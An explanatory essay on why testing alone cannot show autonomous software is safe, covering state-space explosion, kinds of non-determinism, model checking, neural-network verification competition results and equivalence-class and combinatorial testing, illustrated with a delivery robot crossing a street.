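# Why Testing Alone Cannot Show That Autonomous Software Is Safe: State-Space Explosion and Non-Determinism

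## What does a test show, and what makes autonomous software hard to test?

Autonomous software controls a machine or carries out a task without a person supervising it from moment to moment. It can drive a car, fly an aircraft, run a satellite or, in purely digital form, manage investments. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, compared 45 papers with the views of people in industry and found no universal definition. Both groups broadly agreed, however, on the core idea that an autonomous system does its job in an unstructured environment without human supervision.

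Before autonomous software goes into service, its makers test it by running all or part of it in situations they choose and checking what happens. Testing finds many faults. To judge whether it can also show that the software is safe, we first need to know what a single test establishes.

### One test, taken apart

A test case has a starting condition, a sequence of inputs, and a rule for deciding whether the result is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot that moves at 1 metre per second has to cross a side street 6 metres wide. In one test case, the robot starts at the kerb on a dry afternoon, with one car 60 metres away and approaching at 30 kilometres an hour. The inputs are the camera and radar readings the software receives over the next minute. The robot passes if it is on the far pavement by the end of that minute and has never come within a metre of a moving car.

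The test oracle is whatever applies that rule. It may be an engineer or a script that reads the recorded positions. Oracles have faults too. A script that measures from the centre of the robot instead of the edge will pass some runs that should fail.

The robot's state is everything it has stored at one moment that can affect what it does next. This includes its speed and planned path, and may also include a record that a cyclist went behind a parked van two seconds ago. Two robots receiving the same camera image can act differently because only one has the cyclist in memory, so a test case needs a sequence of inputs rather than a single image.

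Coverage is the share of some defined set that the tests have exercised. Suppose the team lists four car distances, three car speeds and two kinds of light, which makes 24 combinations. If it tests 18 of them, coverage of the list is 75%. The list doesn't include wet leaves on the kerb ramp, so coverage would still be 75% even if the robot slid on them every time.

The team could feed the robot's software a recording of a real junction, but the recorded car keeps to 30 kilometres an hour whatever the robot does. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change its next inputs. For example, if it rolls forward, the driver brakes and the next camera frame shows a slower car. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* describes the same loop in software that adjusts itself while running, which reacts to uncertainty around it and may influence that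 uncertainty in turn. Crossing a road is a closed loop in real life, so a replay tests only part of the task. But in a closed-loop test, the testers set up the scene without writing the whole input sequence, because much of it depends on what happens during the run.

### What a pass establishes

Suppose the robot sets off at once. It needs 6 seconds to cross, the car needs 7.2 seconds to arrive, and the oracle records a pass. The team now knows that this version of the software, starting from this state and given these inputs, behaved once in a way that this oracle accepted.

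A car that starts 45 metres away arrives after 5.4 seconds, when the robot is still in the road. The pass at 60 metres does not show whether the software would have waited for that car. An engineer may have good reason to think it would, for instance because she has read the part of the program that compares the car's arrival time with the robot's crossing time, but then her confidence comes from reading the program, and the test has added little to it.

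A vehicle can also pass a test by luck. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give the example of a vehicle that avoids hitting a pedestrian only because its route planner, which picks paths partly at random, happened to pick one that went elsewhere. The detector might never have registered the pedestrian. They argue that a credible safety case has to show that the vehicle passed each type of test because it operates safely rather than by luck.

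A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single collision refutes the claim that the robot always crosses safely, provided the oracle and the test equipment were working correctly. The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, at a NATO-sponsored conference in Rome in October 1969, whose proceedings Buxton and Randell (1970) edited as *Software Engineering Techniques*. The computing pioneer Alan Perlis had suggested that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the testing problem. Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

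Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs* gives the argument behind the remark. His university had a computer that multiplied numbers of 27 binary digits, and he asked how one could be sure that it multiplied correctly. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications of two such numbers. The machine did about 2¹⁴ per second, so trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users had to rely on every one, because a programmer writes "a times b" without knowing which numbers will turn up. He thought sampling would not solve the problem either, since a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases.

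Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, and that even with infinitely many inputs, tests show the absence of bugs for the inputs tested. Both points are right, but they depend on the same input always giving the same output, as it did for the multiplier. If the robot can behave differently when a test case is repeated, passing once does not show the absence of bugs even for that case.

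Dijkstra's criticism of testing applied to black boxes, mechanisms that people judge only by their inputs and outputs. Someone who studies the inside of a mechanism can reason that if a few cases work, all the others must work too. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he went further, urging programmers to develop a program and the proof of its correctness together. He acknowledged that this is possible only for programs simple enough for a person to reason about. The deep-learning parts of autonomous systems do not fit that description well, because a decision can pass through hundreds of layers and involve millions of parameters, as Song and colleagues note. Nobody wrote those parameters one by one with a proof in mind, so engineers again face something close to a black box.

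### Without an operator

All this was true of software long before driverless cars. People have accepted it in many machines because a person was there to catch what the testers missed. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a plan for research on testing autonomous systems, describes the human operator of current automated systems as the ultimate monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism. It adds that certification is often based on the assumption that the operator can make up for brittleness, the inability of software to cope with errors or new situations.

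If the delivery robot has a remote driver, the testers have a bounded job. They must show that the software works in the situations it was built for, and that the driver can notice trouble and take over in the rest, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Without the driver, the software must handle every situation that she would have dealt with, and must also recognise when something odd is going on. Human intervention is impractical for some systems, such as satellites, which Song and colleagues mention have to respond to hazards for years after launch.

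The Department of Defense draws a line here between automation and autonomy. An automated system performs only the specific actions that its designers gave it. An autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody pre-programmed or anticipated before deployment. On that definition the trouble with testing is almost built in, because nobody can write a test case for a situation that nobody has anticipated. The best that testers can do is to surprise the software with things its developers had not thought of, and hope that the surprises out in the world are of a similar sort. (Some of the practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed would reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that go on changing themselves. Others count fixed rule-based systems as well. Both sorts have lost the operator, so the point holds for either.)

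Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, identify five areas that make self-driving vehicles hard to test: the absence of a driver, complex requirements, non-deterministic algorithms, learning from examples, and the need for the vehicle to keep operating after a part has failed. They start from the "V" process of ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, in which each type of test checks the system against a particular design or requirement document. They complain that testing in practice often amounts to finding a bug, patching it, and testing again.

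Their analysis shows three limits on testing. The most obvious is that complete testing is infeasible, because each new factor multiplies the number of cases.

Another difficulty is that an edge case, which is a rare situation or a rare combination of ordinary ones, may appear only after a very specific sequence of inputs. Suppose the team wants to know what the robot does when a car pulls out from behind the van while the robot is halfway across and a pram blocks the way back. The robot has to leave the kerb at just the right moment, but its software controls when it leaves. If it waits half a second longer than last time, the situation never arises and the team has tested something else.

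A test may also have more than one correct behaviour. With the car 60 metres off, the robot can go at once, with 1.2 seconds to spare, or let the car pass and then go. Both satisfy the rule, so the oracle has to check whether the behaviour falls within an acceptable range instead of comparing the run with one stored answer. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that the oracle itself becomes safety-critical. More testing does not help with this limit, because a bad oracle's verdicts remain unreliable however many runs it judges.

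Koopman and Wagner thought it was feasible to separate an autonomous vehicle's most complex functions from simpler safety functions, so that existing safety methods could cover the simpler ones. They were much less sure that the complex functions could be certified.

### "State-space explosion" and the word "non-deterministic"

A year earlier, the Department of Defense had grouped much of this under "State-Space Explosion", the first challenge on its list. The state space is the set of all states that the system and its surroundings can be in. The department argues that because autonomous systems are adaptive, intelligent or capable of learning, the space of their decisions is either non-deterministic or "intractably complex". That space grows exponentially as conditions, factors and interactions are added, so nobody can search or test it exhaustively. The department's second challenge, unpredictable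 environments, makes the explosion worse because other actors make their own decisions in response to the system, and because the system's decisions can depend on what happened earlier.

The strategy is right that autonomous software has too many possible states to test, but it is inconsistent about past practice. It describes testing all possible states as the standard practice that autonomy now puts out of reach, then some pages later calls it a misguided assumption that current software has been exhaustively tested. The later passage is correct, since exhaustive testing was already impractical for Dijkstra's multiplier, which was a single instruction in one machine. Autonomy increases the amount of behavior that goes untested and also removes the human operator who could step in when something went wrong.

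The shared heading causes more trouble, because size and non-determinism damage a test in different ways. Both can come from concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. According to the software newsletter Computer Things, even small amounts of concurrency enlarge the state space hugely. If size is the only problem, each test settles its own case, but the team runs out of time to test them all. If the same case can end in different ways, a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred will go unnoticed in ten repeats about nine times in ten. The department's wording further blurs the distinction by explaining "non-deterministic" as output that "cannot be predicted due to multiple possible outcomes for each input", when plenty of software that a person can't predict still has exactly one outcome for each input.

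It helps to pull apart four things that people mean by the word.

Some software makes random choices by design. Examples include the randomised path planner that Koopman, Kane and Black describe and a neural network, from NASA slides on adaptive flight control, that starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its output). Testers can make such software repeat its behaviour if they can fix the random draws in advance.

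Test runs also vary in ways that nobody chose and the testers do not control. Two parts of the robot's program may finish in a different order, or a gust may shake the camera. The same NASA slides list atmospheric turbulence and process noise. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) distinguishes actual from apparent non-determinism and names hidden variables as a cause. If the robot brakes late only when its disk is nearly full, and nobody records how full the disk is, its braking looks random even though it depends on disk space.

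People also say "non-deterministic" when a requirement allows several different behaviours. The robot that may either go or wait has such a requirement, so no single output is the correct one. The requirement is under-determined whatever software is used, even if the software makes the same choice every time.

Finally, some behaviour repeats exactly, but nobody can predict it. Koopman, Kane and Black call this brittleness and distinguish it from random planning. A brittle vision system detects a pedestrian in one image and misses the same pedestrian in another that looks identical to a human, but it gives the same answer every time it processes the same image.

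Strictly, non-determinism means that runs with the same controlled starting conditions and inputs can turn out differently. This includes deliberate randomness and uncontrolled variation, but not under-determined requirements or brittle behaviour. Sirjani's *Taming the Power of Nondeterminism* openly uses the term more loosely, so that someone modelling a system mathematically can treat concurrency, the environment and the behaviour of people or AI as non-deterministic and reason about them all with the same tools. That is reasonable for a model, which only has to allow for every possibility. But a tester needs to distinguish deliberate randomness, uncontrolled variation, under-determined requirements and brittle behaviour, because whether she repeats the test, alters its inputs or rewrites the oracle depends on which one she faces.

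The confusion does most harm with neural networks. A trained network whose weights no longer change is a fixed calculation from inputs to outputs, so only the last of the four meanings can apply to it. Things around the network can still vary. The camera feeding it is noisy, the chip running it may add numbers in a varying order, and a chatbot usually draws its next word at random according to the probabilities its network computes. Song and colleagues use "non-deterministic" in a different sense, for systems that keep learning after deployment. The weights of such a system are part of its state, so a tester who restores the old weights along with everything else should get the old behaviour back. A NASA report on the evidence needed to certify learned components in aircraft mostly avoids that complication by concentrating on networks that are static and trained offline. Running the same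 image through such a network a thousand times gives the same answer each time, so the tester learns something new only by changing the image.

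## How fast does the number of cases grow, and can a computer check them all?

Computers can now exhaustively test the single multiplication instruction that would have taken Dijkstra's computer 30,000 years to test. The same multiplications would take 208 days on a computer that runs a billion tests a second, and about five hours on a thousand such computers.

This hasn't helped much, because software now uses bigger numbers. An ordinary function with two inputs of 32 binary digits each has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, one computer would need about 585 years to check them all. Each input is only five digits longer than Dijkstra's, but together the extra digits multiply the number of tests by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which cancels out the gain from using a thousand computers. With two inputs of 64 binary digits, which are also common, one computer would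 need about 10²² years.

State-space explosion follows the same arithmetic: the number of states keeps multiplying, while faster hardware only divides the time by some fixed factor.

### Streets, drivers and threads

Suppose the delivery robot's team lists ten things that can vary when the robot crosses a street, such as the car's distance and speed, the light, the rain and the slope of the kerb. If each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰ combinations. A simulator that takes 30 seconds per case would need about 9,500 years to run them all, and an eleventh variable would increase that to about 95,000 years. Even ten values per variable is coarse. Ten evenly spaced car speeds from 0 to 50 kilometres an hour are more than 5 kilometres an hour apart, and in the six seconds the robot needs to cross, a car going that much faster travels about nine metres further.

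Those are only starting conditions. Once the scene starts, the driver can brake, hold her speed or accelerate. If she chooses once a second for 20 seconds, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion, from a single starting condition. Adding a second driver with the same choices squares the number, to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Letting the one driver choose every half second also squares it, even though the scene looks no more complicated.

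Inside the robot, several parts of the program, called threads, run at the same time, and the order of their steps can matter. If threads A and B have two steps each, and each thread's own steps stay in order, there are six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. For n threads of m steps each, the number of possible orders is (nm)!/(m!)ⁿ. All the steps can be arranged in (nm)! ways, and dividing by m! once per thread counts only the arrangements that keep each thread's own steps in order. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and three have about 5.6 trillion.

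Camera images produce far larger numbers than these. A colour picture of only 52 by 52 pixels holds 8,112 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With 256 levels for each value, the number of possible pictures has 19,536 digits. Nearly all of them are coloured noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can write a rule that separates out the rest, and even a tiny fraction of the total is far too many to count.

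The robot's memory multiplies the number of cases again. If the robot stores ten yes-or-no facts about the recent past, such as whether a cyclist went behind the van, each scene has 1,024 versions. With thirty such facts, each scene has more than a billion.

In a closed loop, the robot's choices also affect which situations arise. If its software always makes the same choice in the same situation, the number of sequences stays at 3.5 billion, because the driver's actions determine everything else. But a new release that leaves the kerb half a second earlier leads to different scenes, so some of the results the team collected for the old release concern situations that no longer arise. If the planner picks at random between going and waiting each second, the number of sequences grows from 3²⁰ to 6²⁰, about 3.7 quadrillion.

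### Inputs, states and paths

These figures count different things, and confusing them can make a reader too pessimistic or too optimistic. For a smaller example, take the robot's lid, which customers open to take out their parcels. The software goes through four stages: waiting, lid checked, brake released, and moving. The lid is either open or shut, so the state space has 4 × 2 = 8 states. The software leaves the waiting stage only if the lid is shut, and the customer can open or shut the lid whenever the robot is standing still.

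The input space is the set of all possible inputs from outside, which here means every sequence of lid openings and closings. It is infinite because the customer can open and shut the lid any number of times. The number of program paths, the routes execution can take through the instructions, is also infinite if the software keeps checking the lid in a loop. Even without loops, each independent yes-or-no branch doubles the number of paths, so 20 branches make about a million. Yet all these sequences and paths go through the same eight states.

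A system's reachable states are those it can get into from its starting state. A state in which the robot drives with its lid open is harmless if the system cannot reach it, but this system can. The software checks that the lid is shut, the customer then opens it, and the software releases the brake without checking again, so the robot drives off with its lid open. (A gap of this kind between a check and the action that relies on it once stopped the control software of a NASA spacecraft in flight.) If the programmers make the software check the lid again at the instant the robot starts and keep it locked from then on, the bad state is still one of the eight, but only the other seven are reachable.

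Counting states instead of orders also gives smaller figures for threads. A thread with ten steps is always at one of eleven points, so two such threads have 121 combinations of positions, and each of the 184,756 possible orders of their steps passes only through these. Three threads have 1,331 combinations and 5.6 trillion orders. If the threads share data and the order affects what they store, there are more states than this. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of threads. Ten threads of ten steps have about 26 billion combinations of positions, which is far fewer than their roughly 10⁹² orders.

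### "Billions to trillions of combinations"

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the conditions and scenarios a military system may encounter "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". It lists ten weather factors, such as humidity and sun angle, eight terrain factors, and seven kinds of background clutter, including wildlife and bystanders.

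It shows no calculation, but 25 factors with two levels each give 33.5 million combinations. Three levels give 847 billion, and four give more than a quadrillion. The department's range therefore fits roughly three levels per factor, such as cold, mild and hot. Including the threats, friendly units, distances and timing that the department also lists would push the total above that range.

A few pages later, the Department of Defense recommends simulation that runs faster than real time and can examine the software "over trillions of scenarios". Even that many scenarios would not cover every case. The department itself calls the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world "unmanageably large", and accepts that this effectively rules out comprehensive testing of the whole system. It is right about this, although it also writes that modelling and simulation offer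 a solution for all operational conditions and edge cases.

Computing time is not the main reason. A trillion scenarios of one minute each contain 1.9 million years of operation. A team could get through them in a year with 1,900 simulators that each run a thousand times faster than real time, which is expensive but not absurd. (The department warns that some autonomy software may run properly only in real time. Such software would need 1.9 million simulators.)

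A bigger problem is that the count covers only starting scenes, even with distances and timing added. From each scene, the driver in the earlier example can act in 3.5 billion ways, so a trillion scenes lead to about 3.5 × 10²¹ runs. The count also omits whatever the software already has in memory when the scene begins, as well as the values between the levels. For example, a fault that appears only around freezing point, when snow is wet enough to stick to the lens, can fall between "cold" and "mild".

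The simulators also get through so many scenes only by simplifying them. The Department of Defense acknowledges that methods covering large numbers of circumstances are less accurate, and that the most accurate tests are too slow and costly to cover many. It advises testers to run large batches of simulations on single components first, find where the software clearly fails or clearly succeeds, and then use the accurate tests for the conditions in between. If the accurate tests give different results from the simulations, the model behind the simulations is usually flawed. This is a sensible way to use a test budget, but it leaves most cases untested, and testers must still show that the chosen cases represent the others.

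### Searching a model instead of running tests

Model checking is another way to deal with very many cases. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system, made up of states and the steps between them. The engineer also supplies a property, such as "the robot never moves with its lid open". A tool then searches the model's states and either finds a way to reach one that violates the property or establishes that there is none. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, pioneered model checking in the early 1980s.

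The simplest form is explicit search. The tool begins with the starting state, lists every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and skips any it has already listed. For the first version of the lid software, it reaches the bad state after four steps and reports them: check, open, release, start. An engineer can replay that sequence to see what went wrong. For the corrected version, it lists seven states, finds no more and stops. By then it has covered every sequence of openings and closings, however long, which no finite number of tests could do.

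Explicit search saves so much work because it visits each state once, no matter how many paths lead there. To do this, it must keep a list of the states it has visited. Storing ten billion states at 100 bytes each takes a terabyte of memory, and one more yes-or-no variable can double that. Most of the later research in the field has been about how to avoid storing this list.

Symbolic model checking describes a whole set of states with one formula. "The lid is open" covers four of the eight states, and "the counter is below 2³¹" covers about two billion values of a 32-bit counter. In one calculation, the tool finds a formula for all the states the system can reach in one more step. Many tools store these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. However, nobody can be sure beforehand how compact a diagram will be. Some sets have no short description,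 and a bad ordering of the questions can make an otherwise small diagram very large. For multiplication, Dijkstra's example, the diagrams grow exponentially under any ordering.

Partial-order reduction cuts the number of interleavings a tool has to check. If one thread writes to a log while another reads the battery gauge, the system ends up in the same state whichever goes first, so the tool explores only one order. For two threads of ten independent steps each, it explores one order instead of 184,756 and visits 21 states instead of 121. The answer is still exact, as long as the steps are independent and the property does not depend on the dropped orders. But the method saves little when threads share data, as they constantly do in a robot whose tracker, planner and motor control all use one map of the surroundings. The customer's hand and the software's lid check are not independent either,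 which is how the lid fault came about.

Abstraction removes detail from a model. A coarse model might record the car's distance only as "near" or "far" instead of in centimetres. It must allow everything the detailed model allows, and will usually allow more. So if the coarse model contains no collision, neither does the detailed one. If the tool finds a collision in the coarse model, it has to check whether the detailed model permits it. For example, if the coarse model leaves out speed, a "far" car may reach the robot within a second, which no car in the detailed model can do from 60 metres away. The tool discards that false alarm, adds a few bands of speed to the coarse model and searches again. This loop is called abstraction with refinement. It can save a lot of work when a few details are enough to prove or rule out a collision, but it can also keep adding details until the coarse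 model is as unmanageable as the original.

Bounded search checks runs only up to a fixed length. The tool writes out the model for, say, 60 steps as one large logical formula, and a solver checks whether any choice of inputs leads to a bad state within those steps. This method needs no list of visited states and is good at finding faults close to the start. But if the solver finds no bad state, that result covers only those 60 steps. A 32-bit counter that ticks every millisecond overflows after almost 50 days, or about 4.3 billion steps, which a bounded search would not normally reach. The 60-step result covers longer runs only if the engineer can also show that no new state appears after step 60.

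Tools that combine these methods work extremely well on some designs. Engineers use them mostly on hardware, where the number of states is finite. For software in general, no algorithm can decide every property of every program, however much time it has. Learned systems are even harder to check. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) note in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that state-space explosion makes formal methods difficult to scale, and that these systems will probably face states in the field that they have not encountered before and will still have to act.

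### What verifiers can do with neural networks

A trained image classifier is hard to check because of the number of possible input pictures, not because it has a long history of states to search. A verification tool tries to prove a statement about every input in some region, for example that the classifier will still label a particular photograph of a stop sign as a stop sign after any change of at most one brightness level per pixel.

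Many of these networks consist mainly of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is not (the neuron is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

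The leading tools reduce the number of cases they have to check by propagating bounds. Suppose a neuron computes x − y + 0.5, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so the neuron is always on and the tool doesn't have to consider the off case. If y lies between 0.8 and 1.2 instead, the result lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the neuron could be on or off. The tool then passes a looser bound to the next layer. If the final bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case and checks each separately. In the worst case, it has to split on every neuron.

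An annual competition shows how far this goes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools from 11 teams on standard hardware. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the 24 groups of questions look like this:

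| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
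| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Tools have become better at checking the collision-advice networks. When researchers first posed these questions, answering one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

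The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property it was given for a network with 138 million parameters, covering changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. It left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers unsettled, although those networks are about two thousand times smaller and their designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. One group of questions came from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its neurons can be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

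No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. Each counterexample is a slightly altered version of a picture the team already had, and the alteration changes the network's answer. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test pictures correctly, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have found these counterexamples.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 84% of test pictures correctly, and for 66% of them a tool can prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 alters the correct answer. When the developers aim for changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy drops to 57% and the provable share to 35%. Across six networks of this sort, about 5% of 60,000 questions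 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Better tools will not remove the difficulty altogether. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed a group of questions that show why. He generated logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems, in which conditions such as "a or b or not c" must all be true at once, and turned each puzzle into a ReLU network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron can check that condition by computing max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons reject values between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives the right output.

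A puzzle with v variables and c conditions needs only c + 2v such neurons, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. This makes verifying ReLU networks NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Four of the tools solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which have up to 100 variables.

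Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. The runner-up, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none in the main track. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the scorers mark a claimed proof wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Its method may suit those networks, but a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time might well have got full marks too, because the question setters had already removed most questions with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

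The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 groups of questions, and the 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 groups. Changes in scores between years are not a reliable measure of progress, because participants propose many of the questions and vote each year on which ones go into the main track.

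### From the model to the road

The corrected lid software is safe in the eight-state model because the model treats checking the lid and starting the motor as a single instant. On the real robot, the sensor reading may be fifty milliseconds old. The proof is still correct for a robot with no delay, but it does not rule out that the real robot could start its motor while a customer's fingers are in the lid.

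Some of the competition's models replace much more of the world than that. In one group of questions, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. To make the problem small enough, the researchers replaced the camera with an image generator that makes each picture from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that stand for all other changes in the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, finding that the property holds in 59 and fails in one. Those answers cover only pictures the generator can produce, which may not include a flooded taxiway. Another group of questions is about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and there a small neural network approximates the drone's physics.

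The regions can also be very small. In the indoor-camera questions, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds. If each proof covers a hundredth of a millimetre either way, covering one metre along a single line takes 50,000 proofs, and those apply to only one room under one kind of light. The questions also give each pixel its own range, so a counterexample may combine pixel values that no camera position would produce together.

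Most of the questions also concern a single input and its output rather than a closed loop. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can handle closed loops, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance over some period. It has to carry a whole set of possible situations from one step to the next. Each step generally rounds that set outwards, so the set can grow until it includes collisions that the real car could never have. The proof then fails even though the car may be safe.

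Many verification methods treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but the chip that runs it rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues had to rewrite their competition rules for 2026 because of this difference. The old rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now fix the software version and the type of processor used to check a counterexample, but admit that the verdict on a borderline case could still change on a different machine.

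Someone also has to write down the property to be proved. This is easy for "never moves with the lid open" but not for "recognises every pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. The image questions avoid this problem because they are only about whether the answer for a picture that a person has already labelled stays the same when the pixel values change slightly. Each proof is therefore like a test case that covers a small box of pictures instead of a single one. For pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, with boxes that reach one brightness level either way, covering every possible picture would take about 10¹⁵⁶⁶⁵ boxes.

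## Can a well-chosen set of tests stand in for all the others?

Testing can require fewer tests than the number of possible cases suggests, because most cases are alike. Suppose the delivery robot's software estimates when the approaching car will arrive and sends the robot across if that leaves the 6 seconds it needs. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car covers 50 metres in 6 seconds. Software that sends the robot across when the car is 60 metres away will then also do so at 61 metres or 90, and software that waits at 45 metres will also wait at 30. The tester needs one distance from each of these two groups, plus a few close to 50 metres, where a programmer may have rounded a number the wrong way.

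Testers call such groups equivalence classes. Erann Gat (2004), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used them in *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems* to answer a widespread belief that nobody knew how to test autonomous spacecraft software. He pointed out that any nontrivial program has an intractably large state space. Engineers had coped with this in ordinary spacecraft software by dividing the states into a manageable number of classes, each with many states but "qualitatively identical behavior", and he argued that they could do the same for autonomous software. Clark (1999), at the same laboratory, had taken the opposite view, that autonomous flight software poses "novel and difficult testing challenges" that traditional flight software does not.

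Gat is right that the number of possible inputs does not by itself determine whether testing is enough. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and engineers trust it after reading it and trying a few sums. But his method works only if the program behaves the same way for every input in a class. Since each test checks only one of those inputs, the tester usually has to read the program to find out whether it does.

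The requirement defines which cases the software should treat alike, but the program may group them differently. For example, a programmer worried about weak radar echoes might add a special rule for cars more than 80 metres away. The requirement would still have one class of distant cars, but the program would have two, so passing a test at 60 metres would not show that the software works at 90. Many faults occur in cases that the two sets of classes group differently.

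### Small changes with large effects

Planning software is a hard case for Gat's argument. Reinholtz and Patel, also from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explain why in *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration* (2008). For most of a planner's inputs, a small change alters the plan only slightly, so if two neighbouring plans are correct, the ones between them probably are too. But in what they call transition zones, a small change produces a radically different plan. For example, if two routes for the robot differ by 2 metres, a parked van that adds 3 metres to the shorter one sends the robot down the other street.

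They expect faults to cluster in these zones for two reasons. The software is operating at its boundary conditions, a well-known source of faults. The plans also tend to be unusual, so carrying them out takes the rest of the spacecraft outside its normal pattern of use too.

The laboratory had already tested a planner of this kind for Remote Agent, which flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999 and was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, report that the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and that nobody would be able to intervene between planning and execution. Just before the experiment, the team used the planner's rules to identify 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, then ran 88 cases at, near or between those times. The tests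 exposed two new bugs, and the analysis indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at only 0.5% of all possible start times.

That success for equivalence classes depended on people who could read the rules and on a mission whose goals were by then fixed. The team could not do the same for the planner's whole range of inputs. It knew of no coverage measure for planners, and it was unclear how to work back from the possible plans to a reasonable number of inputs.

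Learned perception is harder to divide into classes because there are no written rules to read. The traffic-sign networks in the verification competition answered correctly for one picture and wrongly for another that differed only slightly, though a person would put both in the class "stop sign". In a ReLU network, each pattern of on and off neurons could serve as a class, but there are far too many patterns to test one by one.

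### Covering pairs and triples

Combinatorial testing is useful when the tester does not know where the classes lie. She lists the parameters, picks some values for each, and chooses tests so that every pair or triple of values occurs together at least once. This works if a few particular values are enough to trigger each failure.

If ten parameters of the street crossing have ten values each, any two of them have 100 pairs of values. A test includes only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. A simple rule covers every pair of values for every two parameters in 121 tests. The parameters are numbered from 0 to 9, as are the values of each. There is one test for every a and b from 0 to 10, in which parameter i takes the remainder of a + i × b after division by 11. Because 11 is prime, any two parameters take each pair of remainders in exactly one test. A remainder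 of 10 matches no value, so the tester can use any value there. So few tests are enough because each one covers a pair of values for all 45 pairs of parameters at once.

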